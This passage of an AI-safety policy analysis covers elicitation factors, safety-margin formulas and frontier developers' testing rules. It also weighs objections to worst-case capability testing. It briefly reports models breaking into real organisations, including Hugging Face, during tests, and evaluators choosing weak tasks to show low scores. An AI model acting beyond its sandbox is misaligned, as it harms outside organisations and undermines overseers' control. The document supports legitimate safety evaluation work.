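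Suppose the measured horizon is one hour, the threshold is eight hours and the elicitation factor is 1.5. The true horizon is then 1.5 hours, and it has to grow by a factor of about 5.3, or 2.4 doublings, to reach the threshold. That would take about 19 months if the horizon doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, but only about 11 months if it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated three months later.

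| Elicitation factor g | Months left if d = 8 | Months left if d = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the score is already the model's best) | 24 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 19 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 7 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

A test could underestimate a model's time horizon by a factor of 7, because AISI gained that much just by raising its token limit. A developer that tested with the smaller limit and ignored elicitation would think it had 14 to 24 months before its model reached a seven-hour horizon, when the model had already reached it.

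The doubling time can also mislead. A jump like Claude Mythos Preview's, which Epoch AI estimated at about seven months of progress, would cut the 11 months in the example to about four.

A developer also needs time to act on a bad result. If it tests every r months and needs m months to put safeguards in place, the formula can be turned round to give the highest measured horizon that still leaves enough time:

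highest safe s = T / (g × 2^((r + m) / d))

With tests every six months, three months to add safeguards, a threshold of eight hours and an elicitation factor of 1.5, the limit is about 2.4 hours if the horizon doubles every eight months. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the limit is about 1.4 hours. Testing every three months would raise the 1.4-hour limit to about 2.2 hours, so more frequent testing can partly make up for fast progress.

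T is the least well-supported number in the formula, because nobody has shown how long a time horizon a model needs before it can do catastrophic damage. A mistake in T has the same effect as an equally large mistake in g. The formula describes a developer's successive models, whereas a single open-weight model has a fixed s and becomes more dangerous only as people find better ways to use it. Its developer would have to estimate the largest g that anyone will ever reach.

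### What companies and regulators require

Anthropic wrote a fixed safety margin into its rules but later dropped the fixed number. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the first version, from September 2023, set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation and required testing every three months. It also required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. The current policy uses ninefold growth a year as an illustration, which would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months.

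After a year, Anthropic reported that it had not fully kept to these rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it couldn't predict with confidence how much capability further scaling would add. It considered the resulting risk minimal.

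In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed numbers with a requirement that testers match the effort they expected from potential attackers and informally estimate future gains. Full assessments were now due after six months of accumulated improvements after pre-training, or a fourfold rise in effective compute, because the three-month schedule had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

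Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, sets no size for the buffer and no amount of elicitation. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It has also loosened its commitments about what to do after a bad result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

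Anthropic was honest to give up the numbers, since it couldn't justify them. But outsiders could check a sixfold buffer, at least in principle, and they can't check "sufficiently far away". Anthropic does now state some inability claims openly. One of the main claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company lists as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly with scale. The other main claims concern the models' motives and the company's safeguards, so the case doesn't rest on inability alone.

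AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The company plans to run automated tests often and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, says only OpenAI has committed to testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task, but it found limited evidence that the company was doing so. The post came out before the gpt-oss test, which is a clear example of such testing, though on an open-weight model.

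These rules give autonomous replication less weight than cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts it among the "Research Categories", areas that could pose severe risks but don't yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking. Anthropic's first policy had a replication threshold that would trigger stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company turned it into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first described required those safeguards. Companies therefore seldom base a decision on a low replication score alone.

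Google DeepMind's early-warning tests have alert thresholds that should trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a model reaches the company's lowest cyber threshold when it provides enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Deciding whether a model has reached that level takes a lot of judgement.

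The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its February report describes where they agree. Developers often test models before adding safeguards, after adding them, and as close to release as possible. They should base a decision about a threshold on several kinds of evidence, although nobody yet knows which combination is enough. The report also notes that developers elicit capture-the-flag (CTF) performance in different ways, without a common standard, so their results are hard to compare. One company's low score may reflect a weaker model or weaker testing.

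The members' frameworks also concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups. If testers only have to match the expected attackers, and those are amateurs, a modest effort meets the standard. A low score from such a test does not establish an upper limit on what a government could do with the same model.

The EU's rules address the same issues in general terms. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025) agree to include a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation, though the code doesn't specify its size. They also agree to elicit capabilities as well as realistic attackers could, and to send regulators an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how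 its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

The companies and the EU code therefore give a fair amount of guidance on how often to assess a model, but hardly any on how large the margin should be. This is a problem because, according to the formula with g at 1.5, a six-month interval is comfortable for a model with a one-hour horizon but far too long for one with a four-hour horizon. Any rule that fixes the interval regardless of the score will be too strict for some models and too lax for others.

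### Objections to worst-case elicitation

Worst-case elicitation means trying to draw out the most dangerous performance that a determined attacker could get from a model. One objection is that it costs too much. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. But these measures protect all of OpenAI's work with strong models, so only part of their cost counts as a cost of elicitation.

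Spending in stages is a sensible response. Allowing more attempts, raising the token limit and fixing format errors are cheap, and they account for much of the gain in the experiments on small efforts. A developer can save expensive training for models that come close to the threshold after these steps. A company that has already trained a version of its model specially in a dangerous field should also test that version, because most of the money is already spent. However, the results of a small effort can mislead, as those from the smallest CyberForge training set did.

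The objection that this kind of testing creates dangerous models is harder to answer. A developer that trains a model to be as good at hacking as possible creates something more dangerous than the product it meant to assess. The risk exists even without such training, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when their models broke into real organisations, including Hugging Face, during tests.

OpenAI's reply is containment, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists sandboxed research environments among the company's safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI separated its riskiest work from the internet and arranged its controls so that one breach should not be enough to get out. In mid-August, many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold because they didn't yet meet the new standard. That is some evidence that the company took containment seriously, but also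 that it had been running such work without adequate protection.

Training a model on dangerous tasks to test what it could do makes the model more dangerous. How much this matters depends on who will have the weights. If a developer plans to publish them, refusing to do the training protects nobody for long, since attackers can do it themselves outside any sandbox. If the developer keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks, most attackers can only write prompts and build scaffolds, which testers can also do without creating a more dangerous model. Only the risk of theft would then call for worst-case training, and the developer could reasonably put more of its effort into preventing theft.

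Finally, critics can object that enough effort will make any model look unsafe. Somebody with unlimited money and expert data could teach a weak model almost anything, so a test without a limit on effort would fail every model. This is a good reason to state limits on the attackers' skill, money and time before testing starts. Models do pass within stated limits. For example, OpenAI gave gpt-oss worst-case training and still judged it below the High capability threshold.

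As another limit, the Frontier Model Forum suggests asking whether a model helps attackers significantly more than their other resources do. A weak model that needs millions of dollars of training adds little risk if a better one is already free to download. But if every developer compares its model with its rivals' models, they can all justify releasing slightly more dangerous ones. Anthropic's current policy allows such comparisons but requires the board and an independent trust to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on them.

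Companies are also under pressure to show low scores. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators who want a release to go ahead may choose tasks that the model does badly on. Such tasks are easy to find in an untargeted domain.
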